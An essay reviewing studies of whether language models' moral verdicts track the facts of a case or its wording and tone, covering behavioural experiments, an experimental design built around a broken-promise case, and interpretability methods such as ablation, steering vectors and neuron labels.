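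Some of the original finding still held. With the footbridge case described in full, o3-mini approved of pushing 71 per cent of the time and o3 43 per cent, while the other two models never did. Refusals and wording explained most of the difference between reasoning models and the rest in the trolley case, but not in the footbridge case.

Himmelreich also found, by accident, that answers can change even when the prompt stays the same. The same version of GPT-4o answered "yes" to the original trolley prompt in 30 per cent of 1,000 runs on 5 March and in 14 per cent of 100 runs nine days later. A gap this large would very rarely arise by chance. An experimenter who tested neutral stories one week and hostile ones the next could easily mistake this drift for an effect of tone.

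### Do stable reasons mean stable verdicts?

One way to avoid the problems with verdicts is to ask a model what matters in a case. Kilov and colleagues did this with a feature-listing test that uses MORPH-1K, a set of 1,000 generated moral cases. They tested eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and used short emotional stories, irrelevant details and unrelated chat histories as distractions.

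The distractions often changed how many features a model listed, but changed their meaning much less. Kilov and colleagues converted each feature into numbers that represent its meaning, matched it with the most similar feature in the other answer, and averaged the similarities. The averages for the eight models ranged from 0.80 to 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for answers to unrelated cases. A much smaller model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, scored close to the level for unrelated cases under several distractions, so the measure can detect at least severe failures.

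The average similarity could still be high when one decisive feature is lost. If nine out of ten features match at 0.9 and the tenth at only 0.6, the average is 0.87, which would count as very good even if the tenth feature was Tom's promise. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that changes in the number of features might reflect moral differences that their measure is too coarse to detect. Comparing two answers to the same case without distractions would show how high the similarity could reasonably be.

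A model could list Tom's promise, Maria's hard work and the pleasure of the match in both the neutral and the hostile versions, but still reach a different verdict because it gave Maria's hard work more weight in the hostile one. Asking for a list also prompts a model to look for moral features, which it might not do if asked only whether Tom was wrong.

There is some evidence of such a gap. Kilov and colleagues took their emotional stories from *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, which found that such distractors could shift models' moral judgments by more than 30 per cent. Negative distractors were especially likely to worsen the models' choices. The two studies used different tests, so their results don't establish that the same model can identify the same features and still change its verdict. Testing that would require asking the same models, in separate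 prompts, to list the features of the same cases and to give a verdict on them.

### When the facts change and the rating doesn't

A model can also fail by giving the same answer when the answer should change. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) took 30 published moral scenarios and edited a few words, sometimes a single letter, so that the meaning changed. They asked 374 people and four models to rate either the original or the edited version from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical).

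*Average ratings before and after the edit, from Schröder and colleagues*

| Original act | Edited act | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | Cutting it off to shave him | −2.94 to +0.48 | −3.90 to −3.82 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully convicted prisoners | Campaigning to free rightfully convicted prisoners | +2.60 to −1.35 | +3.86 to +3.81 |
| Taking a shortcut in a marathon in order to win | Running on the course in order to win | −2.51 to +1.22 | −3.80 to −3.90 |
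| Setting traps to kill stray cats | Setting traps to kill rats | −2.78 to +1.24 | −3.96 to −1.59 |

Over all 30 scenarios, the edits moved people's average ratings by 2.20 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42. Llama 3.1 70B's ratings moved by 1.18 points, and those of Centaur, a version of Llama trained on data from psychology experiments, moved by 1.25. On the original scenarios, the models' ratings had correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher, so a test that used only those scenarios would have missed this difference.

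Some of the edits are bizarre, such as one in which somebody closes a lift door before "an elderly mosquito" can get in. The instructions warned people and models that strange words were not mistakes, but readers may still have been puzzled, and puzzled raters tend to choose the middle of the scale. People's 2.20-point shift may therefore exaggerate how much the edits changed the morality of the acts. Even so, GPT-4o-mini was wrong to rate running a marathon on the course as immoral.

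Schröder and colleagues argue that the models respond to similarity in wording rather than meaning. Since the scenarios had already been published, the models might also have memorised them and repeated the usual ratings. Testing the models on newly written pairs of scenarios could distinguish these explanations. Schröder and colleagues tested old models, so their results may not apply to models from 2026.

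GPT-4o-mini's ratings before and after the edits correlated at 0.99. A reader who was told that the edits were harmless paraphrases would have seen this as excellent invariance.

### What a decisive experiment needs

No published experiment appears to cross abstraction level with emotional valence, as the grid of Tom's broken promise does. Sauter and Schirmer varied emotion, consequences and personal relationships, but not abstraction. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment on 100 moral scenarios that crosses whether the model must reason in a fixed series of steps with whether it must keep to a single ethical framework. Both factors change the instructions rather than how the case is told.

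A suitable experiment could start with 40 pairs of cases that differ in one important fact, such as whether Tom went to the match or to the hospital. Writers would produce each case in every combination of the three abstraction levels and three tones, keeping the important fact in every version. For example, the abstract version of the hospital case would still say that the person broke a promise in order to help an injured person. The experimenter could then check whether the gap between the model's judgements of the two cases stays the same in all nine combinations.

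At least three writers should work on every case, and none should be a model under test. If hostile wording lowers ratings only in one writer's versions, the cause is probably something that writer does, such as adding insults that imply new facts. Readers would then list what each version states and implies about the act. Before seeing any results, the experimenter would reject versions that differ in anything relevant. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026), annotators who had seen no model output chose which sentence pairs to analyze, and the researchers read no results until the list was final.

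Each version should go to the model in a separate prompt, unlike in Saim and Jiang's experiment. The experimenter should ask whether the model approves in half the questions and whether it opposes in the other half, and use each order of the answer options equally often. Graded ratings would provide a check that doesn't depend on "yes" and "no". Refusals need their own category. The experimenter should also run the versions in mixed order, in case the model's behaviour changes over time.

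With two kinds of question, two orders and ten repeats, the 2,160 texts would require 86,400 answers from each model, not counting the ratings. That is practical, at about one and a half times what Huang collected per configuration. The three writers' texts for one version of one case would yield 120 answers. If those answers split evenly, the standard error would be about 4.6 percentage points. A change in the gap between two cases is calculated from four such percentages, so its standard error would be about 9 points. An interaction in any one pair would therefore be detectable only if it were large, roughly 18 points or more.

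Averaging over the 40 pairs would give a more precise figure, but interactions in opposite directions would cancel out, so the experimenter should also test whether the gaps vary more than repeated runs and differences between writers would explain. More runs can't replace more cases, because a thousand answers about Tom still concern one broken promise.

The experiment also needs small edits that reverse the moral point without changing the tone. In one, Tom would have "refused to promise" Maria his help instead of promising it, and the rest of the story would stay just as hostile. He would no longer be breaking his word, so his rating should rise. If it doesn't, the model's similar ratings across the other versions aren't evidence that those ratings were based on the facts.

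## Is moral content represented separately inside models?

A model that gives Tom's act the same rating whether it is described in hostile or neutral words may have judged the broken promise, or it may have repeated a familiar answer. To learn more, some researchers study the numbers a model computes while producing its answer. They need open-weight models because outsiders can't see these numbers in closed ones. If the numbers represented the facts of a case separately from how someone described it, a researcher could identify the moral content from them regardless of tone.

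### Finding a direction and removing it

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it represents every word or word fragment as a list of thousands of numbers, called an activation. Researchers often use the activation for the last word or fragment, because it can contain information from all the text before it.

Researchers find a direction for moral goodness by running the model on sentences about good acts and sentences about bad acts, then averaging the activations at one layer for each set. They subtract the bad-act average from the good-act average and divide the result by its length to get a unit vector v, the activation direction. The moral score of a new text with activation x is the dot product x·v, which measures how far x extends along v.

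Suppose, with invented numbers, that an activation has only two entries. Activations average (5, 2) for good acts and (1, −1) for bad acts. Dividing the difference, (4, 3), by its length, 5, gives v = (0.8, 0.6). A new text with activation x = (3, 1) then has a moral score of 3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 3.

Ablation removes the direction by subtracting the part of x that lies along it:

x − (x·v)v = (3, 1) − 3 × (0.8, 0.6) = (0.6, −0.8).

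The moral score is now zero, and everything at right angles to v is unchanged. A doubled version subtracts twice as much:

x − 2(x·v)v = (3, 1) − 6 × (0.8, 0.6) = (−1.8, −2.6).

This reverses the score, from 3 to −3. The researcher makes the change partway through the model's computation, lets the remaining layers run, and checks whether the answer is different.

The subtraction captures every average difference between the two sets of sentences. If only the good acts took place outdoors, v would partly represent outdoor settings.

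### Good deeds and good grammar

In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) used this method to test whether models represent different kinds of goodness separately. A good deed, a good sentence and an expensive watch are good in different ways, and people rarely confuse these kinds of goodness.

They began with 17 acts, from donating a kidney to attacking a crowded venue, and wrote each at four levels of grammatical error. The least grammatical version of the kidney sentence reads "I donating me kidney four save stranger lifes." In a second set of 68 sentences, they kept the grammar correct and added an irrelevant object at four price levels. In the kidney story, for example, the nurse's watch ranges from a cheap Casio to a Patek Philippe. As a result, moral value was almost unrelated to grammar in the first set and to price in the second.

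People treated morality and grammar as unrelated. One group rated the morality of the sentences with errors and another rated their grammar, and the two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.05. Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, gave moral and grammar ratings with a correlation of 0.46. It gave the error-free sentence "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" a grammar score of −3.77 on a scale from −10 to 10. It gave 9.29 to a sentence with a mistake in it, about spending one's "retirement saving" on clean water for villages.

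*Correlations between ratings and each kind of value, from Cho and colleagues*

| Model | Moral ratings: morality | Moral ratings: grammar | Grammar ratings: grammar | Grammar ratings: morality | Price ratings: real price | Price ratings: morality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
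| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.00 |

Moral value distorted many models' ratings of grammar and price, but not the other way around. Their moral ratings stayed very close to people's. Large closed models such as Claude Opus 4.6 showed almost no distortion.

This asymmetry is some evidence that verdicts follow moral content. Bad grammar changes how an act is presented in a way that hardly anyone would call morally relevant, and it had no detectable effect on Qwen2.5 7B's moral ratings, either overall or in interaction with how moral the act was. On this evidence, Ben's mistakes in his second language would not count against him, at least if the mistakes did not obscure what he did.

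The evidence is limited, though, because 14 of the 17 acts are clearly good or clearly bad and the other three are as trivial as taking the lift. Bad grammar could still change the verdict on a quarrel in which both sides have a point. The versions with the most errors also changed more than the grammar. In one of them, for example, the narrator attacked the venue "evilly".

Cho and colleagues also tested whether rarity could explain the distorted grammar ratings. Wicked acts and ungrammatical sentences might both be rare in the training text, and a model might give lower ratings to anything unusual. To control for this, they selected versions that were about equally predictable to the model at each level of grammar. The correlation between Qwen2.5 7B's moral and grammar ratings was still 0.40.

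The price ratings may have a simpler explanation, which is that a weak model misunderstood the prompt. The instruction was to "rate the sentence in terms of the value of the purchasable good", and both "value" and "good" have moral senses. The grammar prompt was much clearer, so the grammar result is better evidence that models confuse kinds of value.

The activations of the open models showed a similar pattern. Cho and colleagues built the moral direction from 48 sentences about good acts and 48 about bad ones, and built directions for grammar and price from other examples. At one layer of Qwen2.5 7B, the test sentences' scores on the moral and grammar directions had a correlation of 0.75. Morality and grammar both affected the grammar scores, but only morality had a detectable effect on the moral scores. The relationship between moral and price scores was less consistent across layers.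 They rose together in early layers but moved in opposite directions in the middle ones.

The overlap was already present in versions of the models trained only to predict text, not yet to follow instructions. Cho and colleagues suspect that models learn it from words such as "good", which people use for deeds, meals and sentences.

### What the repair did to moral value

If moral value distorts grammar ratings, removing its influence should improve them. Cho and colleagues altered the moral direction at one layer at a time while the models rated grammar and price. Doing this in the middle layers of Qwen2.5 7B brought the model's grammar ratings closer to people's. The correlation between its price ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer. Ratings of unrelated properties, such as the size of animals, did not change in the same way, so the intervention had not just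 disrupted the model generally.

This is causal evidence that something along the moral direction had interfered with the other ratings. Cho and colleagues describe the result as the removal of moral information, but they used doubled ablation, which reverses the moral score. They chose it because ordinary ablation did not work reliably in their checks.

The difference affects how to interpret the repair. Suppose moral value raises the grammar rating of every good act by two points and lowers that of every bad act by two. If the whole effect passed through v, reversing v would lower the ratings of good acts by two points and raise those of bad acts by two, leaving the ratings equally distorted in the opposite direction.

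An improvement makes more sense if only part of the effect passed through v. If one of the two points came through v and the second came through other routes, reversing v would make them cancel out. The moral ratings support this explanation. Reversing v lowered Qwen2.5 7B's correlation with human moral ratings from 0.92 to 0.68. If v had carried all the moral information, the correlation should have become strongly negative.

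So the model probably holds moral information outside this one direction too, or later layers can rebuild it from what remains. Either would make moral content hard to isolate by removing a single vector. The repair still shows that researchers can reduce the interference without knowing everywhere the moral information is.

### Moral value or pleasantness?

Cho and colleagues varied grammar and price but not emotional tone, so we can't tell from their experiment whether hostile wording would distort a moral rating. The moral ratings stayed steady, but this is only weak evidence that they would also withstand hostile wording, because a spelling mistake or a watch has little to do with blame, while a hostile verb expresses it. In Saim and Jiang's experiment, naming a narrator's emotion changed moral ratings, including those of other Qwen models.

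The "moral" direction may also combine moral value with pleasantness, or consist largely of pleasantness. The good sentences describe people hiding a hunted child or running into a burning building, and the bad ones describe engineered viruses and attacks on cities. Most readers would find the bad sentences more unpleasant as well as morally worse.

The checks on the direction don't settle whether it tracks moral content or emotional tone. The moral scores correlated with people's ratings of 464 other moral scenarios, but immoral acts are usually unpleasant to read about in those scenarios too. The control ratings concerned the size of animals, the temperature of American states and the wetness of weather, none of which has much emotional tone.

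Better controls would separate moral content from pleasantness. They could include a sad sentence without wrongdoing, such as one about an old dog dying in its sleep, and a pleasant sentence with wrongdoing, such as one about a delightful dinner paid for with a stolen card. If the dog's death gets a lower moral score than the dinner, the direction mostly measures pleasantness.

The same mathematics can measure how tone affects moral scores. Suppose an experimenter describes many acts in both sympathetic and hostile words. She subtracts the average activation of the sympathetic versions from that of the hostile ones, which gives a difference of length L along a unit vector u, the direction of hostile tone. On average, the hostile wording then changes the moral score by exactly

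L(u·v).

If u and v are at right angles, u·v is zero, so the average change is too. If L = 5 and u·v = −0.3, which are invented values, hostile wording lowers the moral score by 1.5 on average.

That figure corresponds to the additive shift for tone, but it is measured inside the model instead of in its answers. Because it is an average, it can hide an interaction, so the experimenter would also have to check that driving the neighbour to hospital scores higher than going to the match in both tones. None of the studies of moral directions described here makes this comparison.

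### From vignettes to Reddit posts

Another way to separate content from presentation is to find a direction using one kind of text and test it on another. If it still works, it probably doesn't depend on the style of the original texts.

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* includes a test of this sort on 14 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. The researchers started with short vignettes in which somebody violates one of five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority or sanctity. They added generated vignettes to reach about 200 for each concern, and wrote a comparison set in which somebody breaks only a convention. They used these vignettes to calculate a direction for each concern at every layer. They then applied the directions to Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern, without showing the models the labels.

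They measured how far apart the scores of the labelled posts and the comparison texts were, in standard deviations, using the Wasserstein distance (the average amount one set of scores would have to move to match the other). For the seven models trained only to predict text, the distances at the best layer ranged from 0.16 to 0.71 across the five concerns, and every direction separated the texts better than chance.

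This is evidence of transfer, because a vignette and a Reddit post differ in length, style and often in who is speaking. But the weaker directions did only slightly better than chance. The researchers report an AUC above 0.55 in every case. An AUC of 0.55 means that a text about the concern outscores a comparison text 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

Choosing the best layer also makes the transfer look more reliable than it is. In the version of Llama 3.1 8B trained only to predict text, posts about a concern scored on the wrong side of the comparison texts in 33 per cent of layers, averaged over the five concerns. Training to follow instructions reduced this to 4 per cent in Llama, but weakened the separation for all five concerns in Qwen2.5 7B.

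The directions identify what a text is about more than whether anyone did wrong. A post that praises a nurse and one that condemns a bully may both concern care. A direction could therefore transfer perfectly from vignettes to posts and still not show whether Tom did wrong. It might also detect vocabulary shared by the two kinds of text, such as words for injury.

A stricter test would use the grid of Tom's broken promise and many cases like it. The experimenter would find the moral direction in the neutral concrete versions and then apply it to the abstract and philosophical ones. If helping an injured neighbour scored higher along that direction than going on an outing at all three levels, the model would have a moral score that holds across levels of abstraction. Comparing Reddit posts with the vignettes can't show this, because they tell different stories.

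The researchers also used sparse autoencoders to break the activations into narrower features. These small networks learn to rebuild each activation from a few features, in the hope that each feature will have one recognisable meaning. In one Llama model, some features of care responded to physical suffering and others to emotional distress. Removing emotion from a moral representation could also remove moral content, because distress can be part of what makes an act wrong.

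To check that the directions affected answers, the researchers added them to the activations while the models filled in a moral questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern, the answers rose or fell roughly in line with how strongly the direction was added. Adding the directions also shifted answers about personal values and political ideology, in ways that psychologists would expect from people's answers. The researchers call the moral concepts partly disentangled, which seems fair because they can target one concern, but its direction is connected to much else.

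### Turning a sensitivity up and down

Sauter and Schirmer found that vivid suffering and other added context made most models more willing to break moral rules. They tried to control this sensitivity in Llama 3.1 8B through steering, which means adding a direction in order to change a model's behaviour.

For each dilemma, they subtracted the activation of the original version from that of the version with added context, which should cancel what the versions share and leave the effect of the context. They then averaged these differences over 106 dilemmas, with more weight on those where the context made the model more likely to break the rule. Dilemmas where the context made no difference, or made the model less likely to break the rule, got no weight. This produced one steering vector s for each kind of context.

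While the model read a new dilemma with added context, they replaced its activation x at one layer with

x + αs,

then rescaled the result to the original length of x. A negative α should weaken the effect of the context and a positive α should strengthen it. They tried values from −5 to 5 on 32 dilemmas that they had not used to find s.

Raising α increased the average shift towards breaking the rule, while lowering it reduced the shift to zero and then made it negative. The strongest positive setting had more effect than instructing the model to emphasise the context. Scores on tests of knowledge, language and ethics fell by 1 to 3 percentage points, so the steering did little general damage.

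The success of steering on new dilemmas suggests that vivid suffering changes the activations in a similar way from case to case. If each dilemma had its own unrelated change, an average over other dilemmas would be of little use. But the result is also an average, taken over 32 dilemmas, and steering could have worked well on some and badly on others. It therefore does not establish that the model represents the effect of context separately from the dilemma itself.

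Another problem with the word "sensitivity" is that s may largely be a direction for breaking rules, whatever the reason. Because of the weighting, s comes from the dilemmas in which the model became more willing to break the rule. The negative shifts fit this explanation. Strong steering made the model less willing to break the rule than it had been without any added context, whereas only cancelling the context's effect would have returned it to its original answer.

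Suppose, for example, that the model breaks the rule 20 per cent of the time in the original dilemma and 30 per cent when the text describes suffering. If steering lowers both rates by 10 percentage points, the model follows the rule more often, but the description of suffering still adds 10 points. The sensitivity would wrongly appear to be gone if the steered rate with the description, now 20 per cent, were compared with the unsteered rate for the original dilemma.

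Comparing the two versions under the same steering would show which of these happened. In the main experiment, Sauter and Schirmer steered only the version with added context. They also added s to original dilemmas as a check, but under either explanation this would make the model more likely to break rules.

Even if the vector acted as a true mute button, it would not separate content from presentation, because the context Sauter and Schirmer added is arguably morally relevant. Testing presentation would require a vector derived from pairs that differ only in wording, such as a sympathetic and a hostile account of the same football match. Sauter and Schirmer also caution that their results for this one model may not extend to others.

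### Which neurons respond to a trolley?

The studies discussed so far began with a concept and looked for its direction. Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, instead began with moral prompts and looked at which neurons (single units in the network) responded most strongly. They recorded the model's activity without changing it, so they can't say which neurons influenced a verdict.

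Dasdan and colleagues used Transluce, a platform that gives an AI-written description of what each neuron responds to and scores how strongly the neuron fires compared with its own extreme values. They counted a neuron as ethics-labelled if its description contained a word such as "moral", "harm" or "fairness", except for 88 neurons they excluded as false matches.

The 54 prompts included 31 trolley problems. Fifteen varied how the trolley could be diverted or stopped, for example by a lever, a software command or a bribe. The other 16 kept the lever and varied who was on the tracks. The remaining prompts were 6 role-playing scenarios and 17 assorted dilemmas, policy questions and questions about ethics itself.

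About 5 per cent of the recorded neurons were ethics-labelled in every group of prompts, but they ranked higher in the trolley problems. The highest-ranked one was typically third there, compared with ninth in the other two groups. Ethics-labelled neurons also made up about 20 per cent of the top ten in trolley problems, four times their overall share.

Ethics-labelled neurons ranked much lower for prompts about moral theory. The highest was 78th when the model had to rank the concerns of moral foundations theory, and 33rd when the prompt was about Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development. Both prompts are full of moral vocabulary, so Dasdan and colleagues conjecture that moral words alone don't bring ethics-related activity to the top, but that a concrete choice about harm to identifiable people does.

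If they are right, the abstraction level of a case affects how a model processes it. Results from some of the other prompts fit this view. The highest-ranked ethics-labelled neuron came second when a stranded spaceship crew considered cannibalism, and third when a mayor had to decide whether to hand over a refugee who faced execution. But it also came second for a policy question about America's role in the world, which involves no identifiable victim, and only 37th for a surgeon deciding whether to give a dying child false memories.

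The theory prompts also called for a different kind of answer, a ranking or a set of percentages, and the model's largest groups of active neurons included some for mathematics. The task may have pushed the ethics-labelled neurons down the list, regardless of abstraction level. Testing the conjecture would require asking the same question about concrete and abstract versions of the same case.

Some neurons also responded to the specific wording of the trolley problems. A neuron described as responding to levers being pulled was among the five strongest neurons without an ethics label in 7 of the 16 prompts that kept the lever, but in only 1 of the 15 that varied the mechanism. Neurons for "junction" and "override" ranked near the top when the mechanism involved something similar. Dasdan and colleagues suggest that such neurons might let incidental wording influence the verdict, which they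 call the vocabulary-trap hypothesis. However, the model has to recognise the word "lever" to understand the story, so one would expect this activity even if the word had no effect on the verdict.

The records cover both the prompt and the model's answer, and they don't show which word activated a neuron. Discussing utilitarianism in the answer may itself activate ethics-labelled neurons. Some of the difference between trolley problems and policy questions could therefore come from what the model wrote after it had settled on an approach.

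Much of the result also depends on one neuron, whose description mentions ethical dilemmas, utilitarianism and saving people. It was in the top ten for all 31 trolley problems. When Dasdan and colleagues removed its ethics label, the highest-ranked ethics-labelled neuron in those problems typically fell from third place to sixth or seventh, and the share of ethics-labelled neurons in the top ten halved. This neuron may respond to harm or only to the famous trolley story. Testing it on the disguised version with the leaking gas pipe would help distinguish the two.
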